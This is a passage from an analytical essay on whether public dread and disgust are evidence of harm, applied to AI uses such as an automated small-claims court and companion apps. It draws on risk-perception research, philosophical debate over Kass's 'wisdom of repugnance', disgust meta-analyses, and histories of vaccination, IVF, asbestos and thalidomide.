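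A later experiment tested this with invented data. Some people saw a table of results for a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, though the large count of 223 can obscure this. Other people saw the same numbers presented as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. More numerate people were better at interpreting the skin cream results. With the gun data, their advantage appeared mainly when the correct answer suited their politics.

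This second result may not hold up. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand looked for the same pattern in a large national sample in 2023 and found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The safer conclusion is that numeracy often fails to reduce disagreement, rather than that it increases it.

The evidence is thinner for AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 US adults into four groups by their answers about AI. The largest group, "Concerned Pragmatists", made up 42.8%, and 29.1% were in "Extreme Alarm". People who were more concerned about AI also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers as more serious problems where they lived. The researchers take this as support for the idea that people view all hazards through one worldview. That may be so, but concern about drunk driving isn't an obvious sign of group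 loyalty, and people who worry easily, or who call most things a major problem in surveys, would give the same answers.

The court could easily check for group loyalty by comparing error estimates from claimants with different politics. If the estimates differ widely among people with the same experience of small claims, at least some of the estimates reflect something other than knowledge of the program.

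### Whether dread is a mistake

Researchers who accept most of these findings still disagree about what governments should do with them. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, Linnerooth-Bayer describes a common complaint among economists that officials overreact to unlikely but striking dangers, such as nuclear accidents, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking. These economists argue that this misdirects resources and leads to avoidable deaths.

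Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, defended a version of this complaint in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's collected work. He argued that when the public disagrees with experts, it is usually because the experts know more of the facts. People judge by whatever comes to mind, overlook the new risks that a safety measure can create, and neglect probability when their feelings are strong. In one of his experiments, law students said what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer. Making the risk ten times larger raised their offers by much less than ten times. Sunstein accepts that some deaths are worse than others, for example because they involve more suffering or fall unfairly on the poor. But he wants regulators to correct mistaken beliefs with cost-benefit analysis and to respond only to values that people still hold after the correction.

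Slovic replies that the experts' measure also contains value judgements. He gives the example of American coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal but deaths per miner rose slightly. Whether mining became safer depends on whether the purpose is to produce coal or to protect miners, and counting deaths cannot settle which measure is right. Counting annual deaths also treats the death of a climber who chose the mountain the same as the death of a child living near a leaking chemical plant. Lay people who rate the plant as riskier are taking account of consent, control and fairness.

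The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser holds that emotions such as sympathy and indignation are themselves a way of understanding moral facts, whereas Slovic tends to describe feeling as a fast system that slower reasoning may need to correct. Suppose the court gave the program to people who couldn't afford a lawyer and kept human judges for everyone else. In her view, a claimant's indignation would register something true about the arrangement that the error rate doesn't measure. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, but she thinks people can correct them partly through other emotions, as when sympathy for patients who need a treatment tempers someone's fear of it.

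Sunstein has the better case on probabilities. Concerns about fairness don't make homicide as common as stroke, and indignation about the court's program doesn't show how often it errs. Slovic and Roeser have the better case on which harms belong on the list and how bad each of them is. A single dread rating mixes these two kinds of judgement. Suppose one system kills 10 people every year, while another has a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing 1,000 and otherwise kills nobody. Both kill an average of 10 people a year. Someone who understands this and still prefers the first system is expressing a value, and perhaps a sensible one, since losing 1,000 people at once can destroy a town. But someone who prefers it because she thinks the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 is making a factual claim, and better evidence might change her mind.

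In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judged risk differently or more accurately. Both sides had largely taken such a difference for granted. The early studies had weak methods. For example, the 15 experts who ranked nuclear power twentieth included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, who were unlikely to be authorities on hazards as different as reactors and mountain climbing. In later studies, the experts also differed from the public in sex, education and other characteristics known to affect judgements of risk.

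Their second point matters more for AI. The correlation of 0.92 between the experts' judgements and annual deaths shows that the experts took "risk" to mean deaths and knew the published figures. It is weak evidence of how well they would judge a hazard without published figures, and most new uses of AI have none. The larger American surveys found different attitudes among AI experts and the public, but they didn't test which group was right.

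### Failures of generative AI that people notice and miss

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 short scenarios, many adapted from real incidents, to illustrate 12 ways generative AI can fail. Half the versions described only a use, such as asking Waso for a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and left people to say what could go wrong. The other half also described the failure, such as Waso suggesting a recipe that contains a cereal with nuts.

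When people had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8% of the answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination (the chatbot making something up). People rarely mentioned malicious use or developers' improper collection and use of data, although both are common in reported incidents. Li and colleagues suggest that users notice the failures they can see on their own screens. The few people who didn't use AI mentioned data collection more often, and concern about it may be why some of them don't use AI.

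The sample was unusual, since 93% of the participants already used generative AI. Most scenarios also cast participants as the user, which may have made them less likely to think of users with bad intentions. More generally, people who don't mention a risk may still know and care about it.

In the 1970s, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each reason caused. People who saw the full diagram put 7.8% under "all other problems". For a second group, the researchers removed three branches, including ignition faults. The share under "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but it only about doubled. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

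Someone trying to list the ways a chatbot could fail is in much the same position, with most of the branches missing. When researchers in the copyright survey asked directly about training AI on people's work, most of the public objected. If the court asks claimants an open question about what could go wrong, it should follow up with a list that includes failures they can't see, such as in what happens to their evidence after the case. The court's engineers also need this list.

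People in the Waso study also thought misuse by users was especially likely and physical injury comparatively unlikely, which matches how often each occurs in reported incidents. This match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because collections of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports, which people also read. In the 1970s, people's homicide estimates would also have closely matched newspaper coverage, but that would not have shown that the estimates were accurate.

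### An audience's estimate of the risk of extinction

We have no record to compare with people's estimates of the largest risks they attribute to AI, but we can still see how stable those estimates are. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a book event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

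Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The jump in the median makes the change sound bigger than it was. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The middle ranges are 20 points wide, so the median could jump by 20 points when a modest number of people moved up one range. Of the 35 who changed, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, meaning that a split this lopsided is 3,734 times as probable if people tended to move up as it is if they were equally likely to move either way. The ratio is evidence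 about the audience's opinions and doesn't show whether AI will cause extinction.

People who go to an evening event for a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and this audience started with a median estimate of 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 that didn't assume companies would be unimpeded gave a median of 5%. The matched results leave out about half of the roughly 180 people present. The two researchers were also the speaker and the moderator, so some respondents may have wanted to please them, although the survey was anonymous.

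Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Average confidence also rose, most of all among newcomers.

An estimate that can move this much in an hour is weak evidence about the true probability, especially when the person giving it is new to the subject. Changing one's mind after hearing a new argument isn't a fault, and the newcomers had the most to learn. But although Kestin put objections to Soares during the conversation, nobody gave a talk for the other side. A second event, where an equally capable speaker argued to a similar audience that the danger is small, would show whether newcomers were responding to the strength of the case or to whoever was making it.

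## Testing whether revulsion is evidence of harm

When someone simply recoils from the idea of a machine judge, the court has no estimate to compare with test results, but the recoil could still be a sign that something is wrong. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in connection with human cloning, which, like many uses of AI, people found repellent before anyone had tried it.

### Kass's case against cloning

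In February 1997, British scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal that anyone had cloned from an adult's cell. That June, Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist at the University of Chicago, called for a ban on human cloning in *The New Republic*. Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, repeated the case for a law review. His argument about revulsion runs roughly as follows:

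1. People of almost every kind find human cloning repugnant, including atheists and scientists as well as "the man or woman in the street".
2. In some crucial cases, repugnance expresses a wisdom that nobody can put fully into words. Nobody can give an argument adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest or cannibalism, or even of rape and murder, and this doesn't make the horror suspect.
3. Revulsion at cloning belongs with these cases. It comes from an immediate sense that cloning violates things people rightly hold dear, and not from the strangeness of the idea.
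4. Widespread revulsion is therefore prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning evidence that stands until someone rebuts it. Those who call it timidity or superstition have to make their case.

Kass doesn't think revulsion proves anything by itself. He writes that "revulsion is not an argument", and concedes that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, though he adds that this isn't always for the better. So if revulsion fades, a critic can say that it was a mistake, and Kass can say that people have grown coarser. Both explanations fit the fading equally well, so choosing between them requires looking at what happened to the people affected.

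He also gives reasons that don't depend on revulsion. Dolly's makers transferred 277 nuclei into eggs, implanted 29 embryos and got one live lamb, so any attempt with humans would be a dangerous experiment on the resulting child. That was a good reason to ban human cloning in 1997, even for someone who felt no revulsion. Improvements in the technique would have removed this objection, but not his fears that a clone would grow up in the shadow of the person copied and that parents would come to treat children as products made to their design.

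The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least support. Kass's list of horrors consists of acts that nearly everyone already condemns, so it can't show how often people recoil from something harmless. Suppose that 20 of 100 new technologies prove harmful, and that people recoil from 10 of those 20 and from 40 of the 80 harmless ones. People recoiled from half of each group, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their revulsion carries no information about harm, even though someone could compile an impressive list of ten dangers that people had recoiled from. If they had recoiled from only 8 of the 80 harmless technologies, the ratio would be 5, and a regulator would have good reason to take notice.

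Some items on the list, such as rape and murder, also fit the second premise badly. The victims' suffering is a nearly complete argument against both, and people can understand that argument without a wisdom beyond words.

### Midgley and the thought behind the feeling

The British philosopher Mary Midgley defended revulsion on more modest grounds in *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000). She thought feelings contain thoughts, often ones the person hasn't yet worked out. So someone who says "yuk" to a technology may have a sensible objection they can't state, and the way to find out is to help them state it.

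Midgley thought such feelings could be mistaken. In a later book version of the argument, she notes that disgust can come from chance associations, unfamiliarity or a merely physical aversion, such as a horror of cats. So people have to spell the feeling out before they rely on it. If someone calls contraception unnatural, others can take this to mean that it interferes with a central part of human life. They can then weigh that claim against the benefits, and may well reject it.

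She tried this herself with the revulsion many people felt at genetic engineering. She concluded that they were appalled less by any single project than by the speed and scale of the whole enterprise, the money behind it and the confidence of its promoters. Some of the nearly two-thirds of Americans who think AI is developing too fast may feel something similar. If so, a regulator who replies with safety figures for one product doesn't address their concern.

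Midgley also doubted that objections divide neatly into those about consequences and those about the act itself, because some bad consequences grow out of what is wrong with the act. Slavery, for example, breeds bitterness and corruption because of what it is. Her other example is mad cow disease. British feed manufacturers saved money by putting sheep's brains and other animal waste into cattle feed, which seems to have given cattle a disease that then killed people who ate beef. Many people said afterwards that the farming industry had got what it asked for. Midgley took them to mean that an industry that ignores what cows are and need can expect trouble, even if nobody can predict what kind.

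The same could be true of the small-claims program. Someone who finds it degrading to plead with a machine may have noticed that a court that never has to listen to claimants will be slow to discover when its forms don't fit their lives. But people remember mad cow disease because it went so badly, which makes it weaker evidence than it seems. Farmers also vaccinate cows, which is no more natural, and the cows benefit.

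Her best historical example, unlike Kass's, is of revulsion against established custom. In the sixteenth century, Montaigne and a few others expressed disgust at judicial torture and cruel punishments, which most people around them took for granted. Their indignation made others listen, and attitudes to cruelty gradually changed.

### Contamination, parasites and past mistakes

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that law and morality should give disgust no authority. In her account, the core of disgust is the idea that an object will contaminate us, and this idea often has little to do with danger. People refuse juice that a sterilised cockroach has touched, though they know it is safe. Societies have also projected this idea onto Jews, women, gay men and members of low castes, regarding them as dirty or polluting and using that disgust to justify oppressing them.

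Fischer, in *Disgust as Heuristic*, cites the Nazis' rhetoric of repugnance as the standard example of this danger. He also quotes Nussbaum's claim that disgust is "especially likely to be normatively distorted". Clark and Fessler point out that she does allow anger and guilt a positive role in moral and legal judgement. Anger differs from disgust in that an angry person can usually name a wrong that someone did to someone else, such as cheating them, and other people can find out whether it happened. They can't check a claim like "he is filthy" in the same way.

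Defenders of disgust reply, in Fischer's summary, that such objections either discredit every emotion or show only that disgust can mislead people, not that it usually does. Anger, they note, also misfires, varies between cultures and serves persecutors. Nussbaum's contrast with anger partly answers the first point. But Midgley's procedure is a way of turning disgust into claims that others can check, so she and Nussbaum disagree less than it first seems. The remaining dispute is over how to treat disgust that nobody manages to put into words.

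Daniel Kelly, another American philosopher, bases his objection on the origins of disgust. According to *Yuck*, a review of his 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he traces it to two defences that other animals also have, one against food that may be poisonous and the other against parasites. Only in humans did the two merge into a single emotion. Human groups later used that emotion to enforce their norms and mark their boundaries. A post on the History of Emotions Blog explains that children can learn to feel disgust at whatever their society rejects.

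A defence against poison also has to err on the side of caution, because eating bad food can be fatal, while passing up good food only means missing a meal. Suppose 5 of 100 unfamiliar plants are poisonous, and an animal's disgust leads it to reject all 5 along with 45 safe ones. The animal survives, even though 90% of its rejections are mistakes. If moral disgust inherited the same bias, most cases of moral disgust could be false alarms. Kelly and Morar (2014) conclude in *Against the Yuck Factor* that disgust is unfit for any moral or social role.

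That goes too far. An emotion can become useful for a purpose it didn't evolve for, as fear has on motorways, and societies that teach children disgust at outsiders may also teach them disgust at torture. But if Kelly is right that people learn disgust from their group's norms, a whole group's disgust is hardly independent evidence that those norms are right.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) from a position closer to Kass's own. Caplan thinks moral theory should start from intuitions about simple, concrete cases, but he argues that repugnance has been wrong too often, as it was about interracial marriage. Examples alone can't settle this, because each side can list some. We would need to know how often repugnance is wrong across cases that nobody picked to make a point.

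### Does disgust change moral judgement at all?

Both Kass and his critics assume that disgust strongly influences what people condemn. Psychologists have tested this in dozens of experiments, usually by disgusting people with something irrelevant, such as a foul smell, a greasy desk or a film clip of a filthy toilet. The participants then rate how wrong various acts are, and the researchers compare their ratings with those of people who weren't disgusted.

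Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, gathered 51 such studies, 20 of them unpublished, with 5,102 participants in total. Fifty of the studies tested whether disgust makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. On average it did, by 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19). With an effect of that size, the average disgusted participant is harsher than about 54% of participants who weren't disgusted, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. Disgust accounted for about 0.3% of the variance in people's judgements.

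Even this may be an overestimate, because journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. The effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. Landy and Goodwin corrected for this bias using trim-and-fill. The results of small studies vary a lot by chance, so they should scatter evenly above and below the average. If the low ones are missing, they probably weren't published. The method estimates how many are missing, adds them back and recalculates the average. It added ten studies to the published ones, and the effect fell to −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

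The correction is a guess about studies nobody has seen, so it can't show that the true effect is exactly zero. But there is another reason to think 0.11 is too high. A participant seated at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and annoyance could make her judge more harshly whether or not she feels sick.

Disgusting tastes and smells seemed to be the exception, with clearly larger effects on moral judgement than pictures or memories. One of the largest effects came from a study in which 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* reports that data from 1,137 people in eleven laboratories gave little or no support to that finding. People judged more harshly after the bitter drink than after the neutral one, but not more harshly than after the sweet one, which is hard to explain by disgust.

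Some evidence still favours a causal role. Across 13 studies, Landy and Goodwin found that disgust made people slightly more critical of acts that weren't moral matters (0.21 standard deviations), though these studies share the weaknesses of the rest. In *The physiological basis of psychological disgust and moral judgments*, Tracy, Steckler and Heltzel (2019) instead tried to reduce disgust by giving people ginger, which settles the stomach. Ginger softened their judgements of offences against bodily purity, but only of moderately severe ones. This experiment is closer to Kass's subject than the others because it reduced people's disgust at the act itself rather than adding disgust from another source. It is less relevant to an AI judge, which doesn't involve bodily purity.

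People who are easily disgusted tend to judge others more harshly. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.23 across studies with 72,443 people. But *Re-evaluating Moral Disgust* (Landy and Piazza) showed that sensitivity to many feelings predicts extreme judgements of many kinds. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because some people react strongly to everything.

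The philosopher Joshua May thinks people mostly judge something wrong first and then feel disgusted by it. *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (May, 2018) cites two brain-recording studies in which participants seemed to process what was disgusting about an act only after they had judged it. Both studies come from one laboratory, and May doesn't claim that they settle the question. The everyday evidence is more persuasive. People who give up meat for moral reasons find it more disgusting than people who give it up for their health, and they don't seem to have been more squeamish to begin with. Americans also became more disgusted by cigarettes after they came to see smoking as morally questionable.

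When disgust affects moral judgments, it rarely turns approval into condemnation. In one experiment, researchers hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust at a certain word. People who felt this disgust while reading a story about bribery rated the bribery 91 out of 100 for wrongness on average, compared with 79 among those who didn't, so both groups thought it was wrong. In *Repugnance as Performance Error*, May (2016) compares this to the effect of tiredness, which can also shift people's ratings slightly without reflecting anything they understand about morality.

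One weakness of these experiments is that almost everyone already condemns bribery and theft, which leaves disgust little room to change anyone's mind. Disgust might have more influence on views of new technologies. May describes one study that tested more controversial subjects, including genetically modified food, vaccination and smoking bans. Unrelated disgust changed attitudes only toward regulating junk food, and only after the researchers adjusted for other variables.

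### What Kass and his critics both lose

If revulsion usually follows a judgement, it can't be further evidence for that judgement. A claimant who feels sick about the program because she thinks it is unjust has given the court one objection, not two. The court may learn something about her values from her feeling, but the feeling doesn't make it any more likely that the program is unjust.

Kass could reply that the intuition is the evidence and the revulsion only expresses it, since he wrote that people "intuit and feel" the violation. May's findings don't count against that version of the argument. But it is a claim about moral intuition in general, and Kass would have to explain why people should have reliable intuitions about something as new as cloning.

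Nussbaum's and Kelly's arguments are weaker too, because showing that disgust is badly suited to moral questions doesn't discredit a judgement that disgust didn't produce. A mother may be disgusted by a chatbot that flirts with her teenage son, but if she condemned it because it was manipulating a child, the origins of disgust in parasite avoidance don't count against her judgement. The experiments also leave open whether disgust makes persecution easier once contempt for a group exists, since a bad smell in a laboratory is a poor model of years of propaganda.

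Disgust at a use of AI is not a reason for regulators to dismiss people's objections to it. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment that asked people to choose between committing incest and letting someone come to serious harm. Their beliefs about which choice would do less harm predicted their moral judgements better than the strength of their disgust or sympathy did. When people recoil from a use of AI, regulators will probably learn more by asking what harm they expect than by measuring how disgusted they are.

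May accepts that disgust can help indirectly, by drawing attention to facts that matter. A mother revolted by the flirting may read the rest of the chat log and find that the program had been given her son's age. The log is then the evidence, and the regulator can read it without sharing her disgust.

### Between trusting revulsion and ignoring it

The philosopher Alexandra Plakias has proposed that moral disgust tracks a kind of social infection. On this view, moral disgust keeps people away from bad behaviour that others are likely to copy, just as bodily disgust keeps them away from germs. Plakias treats whether a practice spreads as a factual question, separate from the ethical question of whether it is bad.

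Fischer doubts that disgust tracks how readily wrongdoing spreads by imitation. People readily copy each other in taking office supplies home or hiding tips from the tax authorities, but hardly anyone finds this disgusting. Bestiality disgusts almost everyone, yet news of it doesn't make it spread. Plakias could reply that it would spread if people weren't disgusted, but nobody knows whether that is true. Contagion also doesn't explain why the most repugnant acts are wrong. A brutal murder is wrong because of what the murderer did to the victim, and it would be just as wrong if nobody were tempted to imitate it.

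Plakias's idea is still useful for AI as a question, though not as a theory of disgust. A chatbot that imitates a dead daughter may do little harm if only one family has one. Someone who recoils from it may be imagining a world in which every bereaved family feels pressure to have one, and a trial with a few volunteers would not measure the effects of that pressure.

In Fischer's own account, disgust is a rule of thumb that people apply without noticing: if something is disgusting, and people like us wouldn't do it, then it is wrong. The rule can be good enough for ordinary use without always being right. Its reliability depends on whether the community has sound reasons for the norms that disgust enforces. Most people can't give those reasons on the spot, but Fischer thinks they may reasonably assume the reasons exist until they have grounds for doubt.

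A person can accumulate reasons to doubt their disgust in one area of life but not in another. Fischer imagines Steve, a man disgusted by gay sex, then by open relationships, then by one unusual sexual practice after another. Each time, he looks for an independent reason to condemn the practice and finds none. When a new sexual practice disgusts him, he should no longer trust the feeling. Steve is also disgusted by dog fights and factory farms, and he finds good reasons to condemn them every time. If he is then disgusted by slaughter on a well-run family farm and can't say why, he may trust the feeling, but not indefinitely.

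This is the most practical of the middle positions because it judges disgust by its record in each domain instead of giving a general verdict. But it can be hard to decide which domain a new case belongs to. Revulsion at an AI companion could count as a reaction to an unusual kind of relationship, where Steve's record is terrible, or to a company exploiting lonely people, where his record is probably good. A regulator who has already decided what to do about AI companions can choose whichever domain supports her decision.

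Rebecca Roache and Steve Clarke made a weaker claim for repugnance in 2009, when writing about human enhancement. In their view, it is a reason to stop and reflect on whether something is wrong, but not yet a reason to prohibit it. People who are repelled have to look for the reason behind the feeling, and people who aren't have to help look for it before calling the feeling irrational. For a company about to release a product, this could mean a few weeks' delay and a set of interviews. The delay does little harm if the reaction turns out to be unfounded, but more if the product would have helped sick people in the meantime.

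### Old wrongs and new situations

Why should anyone have reliable intuitions about a technology that didn't exist when those intuitions formed? The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argued in 2014 that usually nobody does. He compares quick moral reactions to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well for the scenes the manufacturer had in mind, and slow reasoning to its manual mode. Automatic reactions become good only through trial and error, and there are three ways for that to happen:

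- Over many generations, natural selection favours people with useful reactions.
- Cultures keep and pass on reactions that have served them well.
- Individuals learn from the results of their own choices.

If a moral problem is so new that none of these has had time to work, a reliable gut reaction to it would be what Greene calls a cognitive miracle. He concludes that people should rely less on gut reactions and more on deliberate reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. Kass said that novelty had nothing to do with the revulsion at cloning, but on Greene's view, the novelty of cloning should have made him doubt that revulsion.

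Familiarity alone doesn't make a reaction trustworthy. Natural selection favors traits that help people leave descendants, and suspicion of strangers may have done that even when it was unfair to the strangers. Deliberate reasoning can't fully correct for this, because it starts from premises about what matters, and many of those premises are also intuitions.

The philosopher Peter Railton, also writing in 2014, replied to this general picture of intuition as a set of fixed presets. He thinks the emotional system is always learning. It builds models of people and situations, much as an experienced driver learns to anticipate other cars, and these models can apply to cases the person has never met. A clerk who has worked in the small-claims court for twenty years may feel uneasy about the new program's questionnaire before she can say why, and later realise that it resembles an old form that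 led claimants to leave out their best evidence.

Greene and Railton agree that good intuitions come from experience with feedback, but they disagree about how far such intuitions carry over to new cases. That probably depends on how much the new case shares with the old ones, and many uses of AI are partly familiar.

| Use of AI | Familiar wrong it may involve | What is new about it |
|---|---|---|
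| A support chatbot tells customers that it is human | Lying to someone who relies on the answer | Very little |
| A companion app pleads with lonely users not to cancel | Exploiting loneliness for money | The company can test thousands of pleas and keep the ones that work |
| A company trains an image generator on illustrators' work without asking | Using someone's work without permission | The product draws on millions of works, and each contributes very little |
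| A chatbot imitates a dead child for the parents | Impersonation, and taking advantage of grief | The parents know it is a program and asked for it |
| A program decides small claims | A judge who doesn't listen | One program decides every case, so it can repeat the same mistake thousands of times |

People have centuries of experience with liars and with those who exploit the lonely. A regulator should therefore take their revulsion at the first two uses seriously as a sign of harm, but still check that the lie or the exploitation is really there. The case of the dead child is harder to judge. Someone who recoils at it may be reacting to a deception that isn't taking place, since the parents know what they are talking to. She may also be right that a company which charges a grieving mother by the month has no interest in the mother's recovery. Human experience supports her revulsion at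 that arrangement much more than her revulsion at the imitation itself.

Unfamiliarity can also make people too calm. Someone who speaks kindly and remembers what you told her last week usually cares about you at least a little. A companion app can do both without caring at all, so a user's learned trust may be misplaced. Nothing in human experience makes people shudder at a program that wrongly refuses a thousand benefit claims overnight, because all they can see is a spreadsheet. If intuitions about new technology are unreliable, a regulator can't treat the absence of revulsion as a sign of safety.

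### Six tests for a particular reaction

The result of each test below should change how much weight a reaction gets as evidence of harm, but it can't establish whether the use of AI is wrong, because a badly founded reaction can still happen to be correct.

1. Ask what someone who doesn't share the feeling could look at to see the problem. Midgley, and Roache and Clarke, expect sound revulsion to yield a reason if people reflect on it. "The program sends her messages on the child's birthday unless she pays for a quieter plan" is something a regulator can check. If long and patient interviews produce only "it's creepy", the reaction should count for less.

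2. Change who is involved and keep the act the same. This follows from Nussbaum's argument that people project disgust onto groups. If an AI companion seems repellent when the user is a lonely young man and touching when she is a widow, part of the reaction is about the user, and that part should count for nothing.

3. Change the eerie or bodily details and keep the service the same. Kelly's account suggests that such details can set off an old defence against infection. Some people could read about a robot companion with warm artificial skin, and others about the same conversations on a phone. If only the skin repels them, the reaction is poor evidence about the conversations.

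4. Find the judgement behind the revulsion and count it once. If May is right, a person who objects to deceit and is also disgusted by it has one objection. The regulator should investigate the deceit and not add anything for the disgust.

5. Look up how similar reactions have fared, including those that proved groundless. This is Fischer's test, and it also answers Caplan's complaint about past errors. The regulator has to choose the comparison cases before she knows how they turned out, and give her reasons for choosing them.

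6. List what the new use shares with wrongs that people know from experience, and check that each shared feature is really present. Greene's argument is a reason to discount reactions to whatever is left over, and Railton's is a reason not to discount the rest. If a companion app has no paid plan and never pleads with anyone to stay, revulsion at how it exploits the lonely has lost its object.

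## Checking against past technologies

Most uses of AI are too new for anyone to know whether the people who recoiled from them were right. Older technologies have a longer record, so a regulator can sort them by how strongly people recoiled before experiencing them and how much harm the technologies later did.

| | Serious harm followed | Little harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong revulsion beforehand** | Poison gas | Smallpox vaccination, in vitro fertilisation, genetically modified food |
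| **Little revulsion beforehand** | Asbestos, leaded petrol, thalidomide, lobotomy, eugenic sterilisation | Contact lenses, photocopiers, ballpoint pens and thousands more |

The top right box holds *false alarms*, strong public reactions against things that proved harmless. The bottom left holds *missed hazards*, harms that provoked little reaction beforehand. Several placements are open to dispute, and nuclear power doesn't fit neatly into any box.

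### Vaccination, modified food and test-tube babies

In 1798 the English doctor Edward Jenner published a method of preventing smallpox by putting matter from a cowpox sore into a healthy person's arm. Many people found this disgusting, and in 1802 the cartoonist James Gillray drew patients with small cows bursting out of their faces and limbs. England made infant vaccination compulsory in 1853, and in 1885 tens of thousands of people marched against it in Leicester. Vaccination eventually eliminated smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980.

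But Victorian vaccination did some harm. Vaccinators often took material from one child's arm and put it straight into another's, which occasionally spread syphilis. People who feared that vaccination would corrupt their children's blood were therefore partly right, though the danger came from other children's infections rather than from cows.

For genetically modified food, "little harm" means little harm to health. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed about 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. They also found that weeds had evolved resistance to the herbicides farmers used with some of these crops, and called this a major agricultural problem. The health studies don't address the objection that modified food gave a few seed companies too much power.

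In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is the usual example of revulsion that faded, but the polls are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In 1969 a majority of Americans told the pollster Harris that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", according to Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*. Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults less than two weeks after the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978. *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization* (Kiefer, 2003) reports that 60% favoured IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child.

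These polls can't measure a change of opinion because their questions were different. Gallup also included a reason with each answer. People could oppose IVF because it was "not natural" or favour it because it let childless couples have a baby, and the second reason is much more appealing.

In *Happy Birthday Louise*, the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against cloning and "designer babies", disputes the usual story. It argues that the first reaction to the birth was wonder and hope, and that some people are rewriting history to discredit opposition to newer techniques. The group has a stake in the argument, but *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’*, a study of the British press, also describes the 1978 coverage as celebratory. Many people may have been uneasy about the idea of IVF and then pleased about an actual baby.

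Some of the opposition to IVF came from experts, while many members of the public supported it. *Robert Edwards*, a history of the biologist who developed IVF with the surgeon Patrick Steptoe, describes "almost visceral reactions" against it from Britain's medical and scientific establishment. Leading institutions began to engage seriously with the ethics only after Brown's birth. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that Australian public approval of IVF for infertile married couples was already 77% by 1981 and reached 86% in 2001.

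Time's *To Fool or Not with Mother Nature* recorded some of the critics' predictions. The theologian Paul Ramsey worried that publicity would stigmatise the child. Leo Abse, a British politician, feared that people would one day choose an embryo for its eye colour and probable IQ. By 2003 there were more than a million IVF children, and being one was hardly remarkable. Abse's prediction has held up better, since some American companies now offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence. People disagree about whether this is a harm, but anyone who assessed the predictions about IVF in 2003 would have missed it.

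IVF's reputation also depended heavily on the first baby, Louise Brown. *A Baby Named Louise* recounts that her parents had to agree to an abortion if prenatal testing found an abnormality, and that doctors ran more than 60 tests on her in her first days. Brown later wrote that it was hard to say what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability. About 1 in 33 American babies has a birth defect, regardless of how they were conceived. So even if IVF had been perfectly safe, the first birth had up to about a 3% chance of seeming to prove the critics right.

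### Harms that few people feared

*Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's history of hazards that governments were slow to act on, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Britain didn't ban asbestos completely until 1999. The warning came from factory inspectors, who had seen what the dust did to workers. Most other people knew asbestos as a useful fireproof material, and nothing about it repelled them. The diseases it causes usually take decades to appear.

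Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in more than 10,000 babies before and shortly after its withdrawal in 1961. Few people recoil from a mild sleeping pill, so public moral reactions were unlikely to warn of the danger. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an expert reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing, without any prompting from the public, to approve the drug until she had better safety data.

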